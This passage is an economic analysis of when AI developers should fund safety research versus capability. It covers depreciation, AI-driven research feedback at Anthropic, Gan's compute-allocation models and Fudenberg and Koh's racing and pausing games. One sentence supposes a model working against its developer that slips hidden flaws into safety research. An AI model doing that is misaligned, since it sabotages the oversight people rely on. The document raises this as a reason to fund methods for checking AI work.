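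The danger may instead rise as systems become more capable. Suppose it starts at a fifth of its final level and rises in equal steps until period five. If safety work depreciates by 10 percent a period, a unit bought in period one is worth 2.0 times as much as one bought in period five. At 50 percent, it is worth only 0.66 times as much. Waiting can therefore still be the better choice if safety work goes out of date quickly and most of the danger comes late, even though some danger is present from the start.

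Gan separates the risk that builds up every month a dangerous model exists from the risk of each step up in capability. If most of the risk comes from the steps, the total depends mainly on how much safety the developer has when it takes them. Under the capability-first plan in the earlier example, the developer adds 20 of its 40 units of capability in periods one and two, before it has bought any safety. Its safety research from period three onwards can't reduce the risk from those first steps.

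### How long a head start lasts

Depreciation also shrinks a leader's advantage. Suppose developer A has 20 units of capability and B has 10, and each then adds 10 units a period. After four periods, A is still 10 units ahead if nothing depreciates, but only 6.6 ahead if capability depreciates by 10 percent a period and 0.6 ahead at 50 percent. To keep its lead of 10 units, A would have to add 1 more unit than B each period at 10 percent depreciation, and 5 more at 50 percent.

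Even without depreciation, a fixed lead matters less as both developers' capability stocks grow. If the chance of winning equals a developer's share of total capability, A's chance starts at 67 percent. After four periods, it falls to 55 percent without depreciation, 54 percent with 10 percent depreciation, and 51 percent with 50 percent depreciation. In this example, growth removes most of A's advantage, and depreciation reduces it further.

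The real industry has been growing much faster than that. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. A developer that had a tenth of the stock and bought nothing for seven months would then have a twentieth, even if its chips stayed just as useful.

This can both help and hurt safety. In the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5 could be perfectly safe and still win. If the lead halves, the highest safety level at which the leader can still win falls to 50 percent, so a leader that wants to use its lead for safety has to do so soon.

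When capability depreciates faster, a developer that pauses capability spending loses less in the long run. If it skips 10 units of spending in period one and then matches its rival's spending, it is 6.6 units behind in period five at 10 percent depreciation per period, but only 0.6 behind at 50 percent. It still loses the income that the extra capability would have earned in the meantime.

### Whether capability helps to produce more capability

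So far, we have assumed that a new unit of capability costs the same no matter how much the developer already has. In practice, past spending can make new capability cheaper, for example if developers use existing models to help build the next ones. Past spending can also make it more expensive, because developers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

Feedback from existing capability works like negative depreciation, so the stronger it is, the more a developer gains by buying capability early. If each unit of capability adds 0.1 units to the next period's stock at no cost, the feedback cancels a depreciation rate of 10 percent. Capability bought in period one is then worth 4.52 times as much as capability bought in period five, compared with 3.75 times without feedback. If each unit adds 0.2 units, the ratio is 5.47.

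AI models now seem to do a large part of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an automation index, which rates how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, carries out, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Work that Claude leads is rated AL4, which means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work is at least at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none is at AL5.

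IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records made in July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so both the evidence and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. The index measures who does the work, which gives little indication of how much faster the research goes. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but those tasks weren't what slowed progress, the effect on capability could be small.

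Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the effect itself. They start from a stock called algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given capability. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 percent change in another. If a 1 percent larger stock leads to more than 1 percent more new improvements, with staff and compute held fixed, progress keeps getting faster. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. At exactly 1, growth is steady, and below 1 it slows down unless developers add more staff or compute. In older industries such as farming and semiconductors, the figure is well below 1. (The capability equation of Jensen and colleagues is a special case of the same family of growth models, with an elasticity of exactly 1.)

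Algorithmic efficiency doesn't depreciate in the model. A constant depreciation rate would slow growth at every point but wouldn't change the condition for acceleration, which depends only on whether growth speeds up as the stock gets larger.

AI adds a further loop, since better algorithms produce more capable models, which can help find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the steps in this loop:

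return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers is greater than 1. The first is the return to research, which is taken to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both been growing about threefold a year. The second is the capability gained when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold, which is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. The third is the proportional increase in research productivity from each extra ECI point, which would have to be more than about 15 percent (1 divided by 6.5) for acceleration to sustain itself.

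Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score rose by 16 points over the same period, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase at about 9 percent per point, compounded. They think the engineers' answers are very likely too high, and research as a whole speeds up less than the tasks that people do, because it also needs compute for experiments. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

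That conclusion is sensitive to the figures they use. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest of the estimates, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. The threshold would rise if research resources are growing faster than threefold a year. This faster growth is quite possible, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding inside the company grew 100-fold in six months. In a July 2026 METR research note, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

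Newer evidence supports the view that the feedback is getting stronger. In November 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using AI in research, and found that growth in compute did not explain it.

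The review has serious limitations. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster. The tests behind the estimate also consist of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate progress.

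In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Over the 16 ECI points that Cunningham and colleagues consider, a speed-up of roughly tenfold would be enough to reach their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. But the employees' figures were the highest answers, from people judging their own work with a newer model. METR's finding of a doubling doesn't show whether the threshold has been reached either, because Anthropic's compute was still growing and the test holds compute fixed.

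Any net feedback above zero increases the value of buying capability early, even if it falls below that threshold. Anthropic seems to be counting on this feedback. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's prospectus, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop" of AI improving AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

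### Why returns can fall

A large speed-up in one part of research may do little to speed up the whole. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take 10 days, and AI speeds up only one of them. Even if that step takes no time, the other still takes 10 days, so the whole process becomes at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It ends when the remaining step becomes the bottleneck, unless AI starts to speed up that step too.

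People are one such bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the limit. AI agents at the company spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. More agents would then add little, but a model that needs less supervision could add a lot.

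Past spending on algorithms may make new chips more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly when developers also train on a larger scale. In an extreme case, capability equals training compute multiplied by whichever is smaller, compute or algorithmic efficiency. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling efficiency alone leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. In this case, a developer that stops buying chips soon gets nothing from better algorithms.

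Ideas can also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly pick the apples within its reach but leaves the higher ones for people, so an agent's early success may be a poor guide to how much it can do later.

METR tested this kind of work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. A further 1 percent speedup took about 16 hours of human work, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it, but they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easier improvements,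 and one small model can't represent all AI research.

Rivalry can also reduce the value of further capability. If a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total capability, one extra unit raises that chance by 2.4 percentage points when it and its rival have 10 units each, but by only 0.6 points when they have 40 each. Two developers that have spent heavily on capability therefore each gain less from the next unit, unless the prize has also grown.

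### Revenue that pays for more compute

Past capability spending can also help pay for later investment. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned $0.40 for every dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's revenue rose 1,368 percent from a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs rose 300 percent.

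These figures suggest that earlier investment has paid off well, but they are averages. They don't measure what another dollar of capability spending would earn, because revenue also depends on prices, the cost of running the models and how much demand had gone unmet.

Returns on capability spending also depend on what competitors offer. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. thezvi attributes part of the slowdown to Anthropic's models comparing less well with rivals' in practical use. A company that gains revenue by taking customers from competitors earns a higher return on capability than the industry as a whole, so competition can encourage it to invest more in capability than companies would if they decided jointly.

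The delay between buying compute and earning money from it also matters. Anthropic links the improvement in revenue per compute dollar to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. In the five-period example, capacity ordered in period four would earn nothing before the end if the delay were 12 months. Long delays are therefore another reason to buy capability early, though a developer can also raise money from investors. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors still finance most of AI companies' spending, based on their expectations, so new compute depends less on current revenue than one might infer from the sales figures.

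Both sources of feedback can also help safety, because revenue can pay for safety research and AI models can help carry it out. According to Mint, in a sample week in July 2026 Anthropic devoted about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development to safety, but about 12 percent of the compute for the AI-driven part of that research and development. IT之家 adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training does, so these shares don't measure the total effort. At 10 percent depreciation, buying safety in period one is 1.87 times as expensive as buying it in period five, or 3.7 times if help from better models halves the cost of safety research by then.

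## When a developer without rivals should pay for safety

In the two-stock example, even a developer without rivals put off its safety spending. In practice, such a developer's choice would depend on its aims. A company that considers only its own profits has less reason to pay for safety than one that also considers the harm to everyone else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan works out how a regulator would divide one developer's compute over time to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. The result is a standard for what would be safest and doesn't predict how a monopolist would behave.

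### Eighteen months of one developer's compute

Gan takes the scenario from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for regulation. The scenario starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI. As before, compute doubles every six months, with 50 percent going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

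Stronger models do research faster, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start. At full speed, Gan's equations imply that the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. Doubling the compute less than doubles the speed of progress, so a developer that halves the share for capability research finishes in month 22 instead of month 18.

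The hazard falls as the stock of safety knowledge, S, grows:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State risk is the monthly danger from a model that already exists, and step risk is the danger of each advance in capability. A developer that slows down faces state risk for more months at each level of capability, but its total step risk stays the same unless it learns more in the meantime. Gan assumes that each kind of risk makes up half of the danger when the developer moves at full speed, and that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability.

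Each time S grows by about 0.69, every later hazard halves. S takes about eight months to grow that much with 5 percent of compute in safety research, and 2.9 months with all of it. Twenty times the share makes learning less than three times as fast because, in the scenario, half of what the developer learns at the 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute. It can come from studying models already in use, for example. The other half grows with the square root of the share.

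The regulator works within two limits. Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit represents a lead over a rival, but the rival makes no decisions. A companion paper by Gan adds competing developers.

### Why the safety spending comes early

The regulator can use the customers' sacrifice to raise the safety share by the same amount throughout, or by more at first and less later. The last three plans in this table require the same sacrifice from customers, and all four plans leave capability research at 50 percent.

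| Safety research's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe if it is 75% at full speed | Chance of catastrophe if it is 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of the rise in capability, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by halfway | 51.0% | 13.8% |

Front-loading safety research lowers the danger considerably, and a plan with a single switch gets most of the benefit. The switch comes after about 12 of the 18 months, because capability rises slowly at first. About 88 percent of the full-speed danger is still ahead at that point, and research done by then helps protect against all of it. Early research also takes little away from customers, because the developer has only half as much compute in month 12 as in month 18 and its models are weaker.

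Gan's formal result concerns the ratio of safety compute to customer compute. At the best split, moving a little compute from one use to the other brings no gain. With square-root returns to both, this means that

safety share / customer share = constant × (A × σ / V)²

where A is the hazard still ahead, σ is the productivity of safety research, and V is the value to customers of a given share of compute. A falls as the danger passes, and V rises as the developer gets more compute and better models. If A halves and V doubles, the ratio falls to a sixteenth of what it was.

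The ratio always falls if the developer can freely adjust both shares, σ stays constant, and compute's growth rate is at least twice the discount rate. Growth in compute alone, after discounting, lowers the ratio by about 10.5 percent a month. To reverse the decline, the productivity of safety research would have to grow by more than 5.5 percent a month. If that productivity rises steadily with capability, it would also have to more than triple over the whole period, and even that might not be enough.

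In the main version, safety knowledge never goes out of date. Gan also considers a version in which it loses half its protective effect between the first model and the last. The ratio still falls, but a constant safety share of 14.5 percent now leaves a 77 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 58 percent. If the productivity of safety research also triples, the best plan may shift compute towards safety later on.

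The direction of the result is more believable than the percentages, which depend on how productive safety research is. Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan set it so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research were a quarter as productive and the underlying danger stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would be 97.9 percent at full speed and 96.8 percent with a constant 14.5 percent share.

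Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. If the danger instead continues at full strength, falling only as safety knowledge grows, the same constant share leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan, the working paper's only author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and reports having checked all the output.

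### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

The extra safety compute can also come from capability research. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level, but it also exposes people to state risk for longer. In Gan's main case, the benefit of the added time is more than five times as large as the harm from the longer exposure. Moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research therefore reduces the danger by 25 percent more than moving it from customers.

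The drawback is that better models arrive later, and so does the compute that becomes free once capability research is finished. If customers can use most of that compute, they lose a lot from the delay, so it is better to take the extra safety compute from them at the start. Gan puts the threshold at 63.5 percent of all compute, so taking it from customers is better if they can use a larger share than that at the end.

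The answer changes for a developer that puts more than about 64 percent of its compute into capability research, because a small cut to that research then causes little delay. Anthropic may be in this position, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though that figure includes free users and the company's own use. Gan concludes from these figures that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. When the regulator can ask more of customers, the best plans also cut capability research, mainly near the start.

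A minimum safety share would be a simpler rule. In the AI Futures Project's example, at least 70 percent of compute goes to customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's equations, capability would then reach its final level after about 33 months, which is 15 months late and exceeds the 12-month limit. A fixed minimum share also loses the benefit of front-loading.

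A developer could also meet the minimum with safety research that makes its models more capable. Gan compares plans fixed in advance with plans chosen by a regulator that knows how safety research works. Under the 11.5 percent limit, not knowing whether safety work also advances capability can raise the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. In cases where safety work doesn't advance capability, the increase is at most 0.15 points, even when the productivity of safety research is uncertain.

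### Doing safety research before anything else

A developer could go further and put all its compute into safety research before it returns to capability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls this "learn-then-replay". Growth in compute makes up for some of the delay. After a year the developer has four times as much compute, so it can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of it instead of half, and use some of the rest for more safety research.

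Suppose the regulator wants to keep the hazard near 1 percent a month, with no capability arriving more than 12 months late. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit. Reducing it to the limit takes about 5.8 halvings, or roughly 17 months if all compute goes to safety research. The developer has 30 months for both safety and capability research.

If safety research is about 30 percent less productive than assumed, the plan can still meet both limits, with an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. But customers get nothing for the first two years, which would ruin most companies that depend on revenue. At the assumed productivity, 7.5 months of learning is enough, and customers lose about 4 percent of the value of their services over five years. The developer still serves nobody during those months, which a regulator might accept but a company deciding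 for itself probably wouldn't.

### Why a growing society might wait

Models of whole economies can favour spending more on safety later. According to Gan, *Life and Growth* (Charles Jones, 2016) divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) similarly divides scientists between consumption and safety technology. In both models, the share going to safety rises as society grows richer, provided that the value of extra consumption falls quickly.

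Suppose, as an invented example, that a safety measure costs two units of consumption and its benefit is worth 1. If a unit of consumption is also worth 1, the measure costs 2, which is more than its benefit. If society becomes twice as rich and a unit is worth a quarter, the measure costs 0.5 and is worth buying. In Aschenbrenner's model, the danger rises and later falls for this reason. People develop technologies that could destroy them before they are rich enough to want to pay for enough protection.

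Gan traces the opposite result to three assumptions. A unit of customer services counts the same at every date, so giving up services for safety doesn't become easier as people get richer. The danger ends after the 18 months, so late safety research can reduce little of it. Learning depends on the share of compute in safety research, not the amount, so as compute grows, each share becomes more valuable to customers but doesn't speed up safety research.

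Changing the last two assumptions weakens front-loading but generally doesn't reverse it. If the part of safety learning that uses compute grows with the square root of that compute, compute growth becomes neutral, but the shrinking danger ahead and the improving models still favour early safety research. If the danger continues after the 18 months, the ratio of safety to customer compute falls more slowly.

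The main disagreement is over the effect of wealth, and it is largely about time scale. A society may become far richer over a century and more willing to pay for safety. A developer planning 18 months ahead has less reason to expect this, unless AI itself makes people much richer within that time. Gan's assumption is therefore probably better for a developer's budget, and the growth models are more useful for thinking about society's spending over generations.

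Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the danger in the short run. One reason is that people spend less time at each level of technology. At a level with a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent over 20 years but 9.5 percent over 10. Another reason is that faster growth makes people richer sooner, and so more willing to give up consumption for safety.

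Aschenbrenner and Trammell allow for exceptions, such as a sufficiently extreme policy failure or a large danger from acceleration itself. In the later version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025).

This doesn't mean that an AI developer should hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the speed of technology as a whole, but a developer can slow its capability research while continuing its safety research. In Gan's main case, slowing capability research lowers the danger because safety knowledge has more time to build up. Slowing raises the danger only if safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan assumes. The case for speed is therefore strongest when safety research achieves very little, and paying for safety research early also does the least good then.

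In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's model, a commenter raises AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people working at once than work on safe AI. If Yudkowsky is right, faster growth helps work on unsafe AI more than work on safe AI.

### Work that has to start early

Suppose solving a safety problem takes five six-month experiments, each of which depends on the one before. A developer that starts 18 months before it needs the answer can finish only three, however much it spends. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed this "serial depth" in a 2014 essay. Early work can also be especially valuable if it sets the direction of a field, improves researchers' abilities or brings in more people, because later work then benefits.

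Ord weighs this against nearsightedness. People usually understand a problem better as it gets closer, so detailed work done too soon may address the wrong problem. A developer that took both points seriously would pay early to train researchers and choose research directions, and leave some detailed work on particular models until those models exist. Ord recommended more such early groundwork over the following decade. That decade has passed, so his reasoning probably favours more direct work today than it did then.

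Uncertainty about when the danger will come is another reason to start early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds that extra work has diminishing returns and that more people will probably work on these risks later, so an early contribution matters more. Applying this to AI, he argues that people may be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon. Such scenarios may be unlikely, but there won't be time to address them later.

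For example, suppose dangerous AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving soon and otherwise arrives late. A developer has 10 units to spend on safety, and others will add 90 units later. Protection equals the square root of all the useful work done by the time AI arrives, and half of any early work will be out of date if AI arrives late. Spending the 10 units now instead of waiting raises protection in the early case from zero to 3.2 and lowers it in the late case from 10 to about 9.7. Spending early therefore gives more protection on average, as it would for any chance of early arrival above about 7 percent.

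*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) quantifies the same problem for a philanthropist who wants advanced AI to turn out well. The philanthropist can save money and earn interest, or spend it on safety research and on influence over AI developers. Cook and Corlouer assume that accumulated research loses about 3 percent of its value a year, while accumulated influence loses half its value every 2.8 years.

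They also assume steeply diminishing returns to spending in any one year. Ten times the money produces only about twice as much new research, so leaving all the spending to the last moment is very inefficient. In their model, the best plan usually spends between 5 and 35 percent of available capital a year during the 2020s. The actual rate in 2022 was at most 3 percent. The best rate is highest when advanced AI is likely to arrive around 2030 and is hard to make safe.

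In one version of the model, the philanthropist learns six months in advance when AI will arrive and can then spend another 10 percent of the money. This improves the outcome but does not justify saving more, since the best plan spends more before the warning than it would without one.

These results rest on weak evidence. The model has around 40 inputs, most of them Cook's own guesses, and he reports sometimes spending no more than five minutes on one. A developer, unlike a philanthropist, also gives up capability by funding safety, so the spending rates don't apply to developers. The finding that leaving safety research to the end is inefficient does apply if developers' research has similarly diminishing returns.

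### Leaving safety work to later AI

A developer without rivals has good reason to wait if it expects to use stronger models as research tools. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Cook and Corlouer suggest representing AI assistants as a final period in which research has high returns, though they don't model the assistants directly.

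Waiting for these tools works only if there is enough time between AI becoming useful for safety research and AI becoming dangerous. In Gan's 18-month scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A developer that did no safety research until then would have to learn roughly five times as fast to match what it could have learned in the first 15 months, and it would face much of the danger before it finished.

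The developer could pause capability research late in the period and give its AI researchers more time. Gan compares pauses of equal length at different dates. Research during a later pause may be more productive, and its results have less time to go out of date, but the developer has less protection in the months before the pause. A late pause also can't undo an earlier breach of the risk limit.

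AI that does research can speed up capability work too, so it doesn't automatically help safety catch up. A model working against its developer could also produce safety research with hidden flaws, and the developer would need a way to detect them before relying on the results. Even a developer that plans to leave most safety research to AI therefore has to pay for some of it beforehand, including methods for checking the AI's work.

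## What rivals do when they can respond to each other over time

A developer that can see its rival's progress can speed up when the rival gets close, slow down when the rival does, or give up if the rival gets too far ahead. The rival can do the same, so each developer also has to consider how the other will react.

### Leaders, laggards and close races

Economists studied races like this in the 1980s, mostly with patents as the prize. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1987) modelled firms that watch each other's progress and respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this work as being about preemption (moving early to shut out a rival), leapfrogging (overtaking the leader) and discouragement among firms that fall behind.

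Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and staying in the race costs 20 (the numbers are invented). If they are level, each has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 30 by staying. If one falls so far behind that its chance is 10 percent, it can expect to win only 10, less than the cost of staying, so it drops out. The leader can then slow down without losing. But if the laggard has a 30 percent chance of overtaking the leader, it stays in and the leader has to keep going. Close races therefore tend to be the most intense, and a big lead can end a race only if the laggard has little hope of catching up.

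In a patent race, the losers lose only the money they invested. When a race can also cause a disaster, even the leading developer has a reason to care how fast its rival is moving.

### Moving at the pace of safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is its accumulated speed, so two years at half speed add one unit. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can end both firms' profits only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, so even if both firms pause, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up. Pacing means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed g.

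Each firm's profit at any moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is greater than β, so both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Development itself costs nothing.

The simplest case has a constant hazard λ whenever capability is above the threshold. Suppose time is in years, g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, and both firms start level at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year, but they face the hazard. If both pace, profits grow at only 0.1 a year and there is no danger. With a discount rate r, a firm that now earns 1 a year has a value of

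1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)) if both race

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.1 here. The firms should therefore accept 0.1 less growth a year if that removes a hazard of at least 0.1 a year. The discount rate affects the values of pacing and racing but not this threshold.

Racing can still be an equilibrium above that threshold. A firm that slows from full speed to half speed gives up 0.15 of growth a year (half of α). If its rival slows down too, it gets 0.05 back (half of β), for a net loss of 0.1. If the rival keeps racing, the firm gets nothing back. It also can't prevent the danger for long, because the rival soon overtakes it and the danger then depends on the rival's capability. Even the leading firm gains from slowing down by itself only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, or 0.15.

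The table gives the values at a discount rate of 0.3.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.12 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.18 | 5.0 | 3.6 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.12, both firms prefer that they both pace, but each wants to pace only if the other does. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma in the one-shot game, where a developer takes the risk whatever its rival does. A believable promise to pace could therefore be enough to get both firms to do so. Each firm can support this promise by threatening to race forever if the other stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing and the hazard never exceeds 0.15. Above 0.15, the threat may no longer be believable.

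Firms already far above the threshold may not be willing to wait for safety to catch up. At a hazard of 0.12, the model's equations imply that two evenly matched firms pause together if safety can catch up within about five months and race if it would take longer. At a hazard of 0.18, they are willing to wait up to about 17 months. Firms that let capability get far ahead of safety can therefore lose their own reason to slow down later, even though the danger remains.

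When safety progresses faster, firms give up less growth by pacing. If g is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two dividing lines fall from 0.1 and 0.15 to 0.04 and 0.06. But when the hazard rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. The best outcome for the firms also isn't always the safest, because patient firms sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

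Nobody in this model pays for safety. The threshold rises at the same speed whether the firms race or pause, and slowing down doesn't free any compute for safety research. The results therefore describe how fast firms build capability, but can't show whether competition makes them postpone safety spending. If firms could raise the threshold by spending money, the public-good problem from the one-shot models would probably return.

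### When a rival's progress is hidden

A firm can respond only to what it sees, and outsiders often learn about an AI system only when its developer releases it. In a second version of the model, a firm's capability becomes visible after a fixed delay, and only then does it begin to produce profits and danger. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces can build a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before the rival notices.

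With the same numbers, pacing can't be sustained at a hazard below 0.1. At 0.105, it can be sustained only with a delay of up to about six months, because pacing is then barely better than racing and even a small secret lead is tempting. The maximum delay rises to about 2.4 years at a hazard of 0.12, and at 0.15 or more, pacing can be sustained with any delay. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every delay, under a somewhat weaker definition of equilibrium. The maximum delays depend on invented inputs, but a longer delay never makes pacing easier to sustain.

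Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. An outside evaluator such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the delay. This would help even if the evaluator could not stop anyone, as long as rivals learned what it found and could respond.

### Stopping for good

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from these remarks and ask why firms that would all like to stop might not.

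In this model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. The danger comes from developing the technology and ends once both firms have stopped. A firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has built, although a rival that continues can reduce those earnings.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some level of technology, the hazard is so high that a firm would stop even if its rival stopped and let it take the lead. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. Competition still takes the technology further than a single firm would. In one of the paper's examples, the formulas imply that a firm whose rival never made any progress stops after about 1.9 units of technology, while two evenly matched rivals may continue to about 3.5 units,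 where the hazard is almost twice as high.

A delay in noticing can change that. If a rival takes time to find out that a firm has stopped, it keeps advancing in the meantime. The firm that stopped loses profits to it and still faces the danger. When news travels slowly enough, it isn't worth stopping first, and both firms racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. With a constant hazard λ greater than α, this happens when the average delay exceeds

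(λ − α + β) / (r × α)

For r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a hazard of λ = 1, the limit on the delay is 15 units of time. If λ is 0.6 instead, the limit is 7. Firms can tolerate a longer delay when the technology is more dangerous, because racing forever is then worth less to them.

Under the same assumptions, firms are certain to stop eventually if news travels faster. But each would rather wait for its rival to stop first. Economists call this a war of attrition. The waiting pushes the technology past the limit that would hold if news were instant, though the excess shrinks as news gets faster.

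Distrust makes the problem worse. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. With the paper's example values, the result depends on the average delay:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 | Stopping together at once, or racing forever |
| Between about 0.56 and 2.3 | Only racing forever |
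| Less than about 0.56 | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

At first, speeding up news about a rival's actions makes things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting to check whether the other has really stopped. If both wait, neither stops. But once news is fast enough, a firm can stop first without losing much, because a willing rival will soon follow.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a shorter delay never makes pacing harder. Its firms know each other's aims, so they don't need to test whether a rival is willing to slow down. Together, the two papers support making developers' progress more visible to each other, but a modest improvement in visibility may not help firms that badly distrust each other.

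The two papers also make different assumptions about what a pause does. In *Racing to Ruin*, danger ends when both firms stop, which is optimistic because people can steal or misuse a model that already exists. Stopping is also permanent, which fits a company closing a research programme better than one pausing training for a few weeks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is closer to the pauses AI developers have discussed, because firms can restart and existing models remain dangerous.

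### How much a prize speeds up the race

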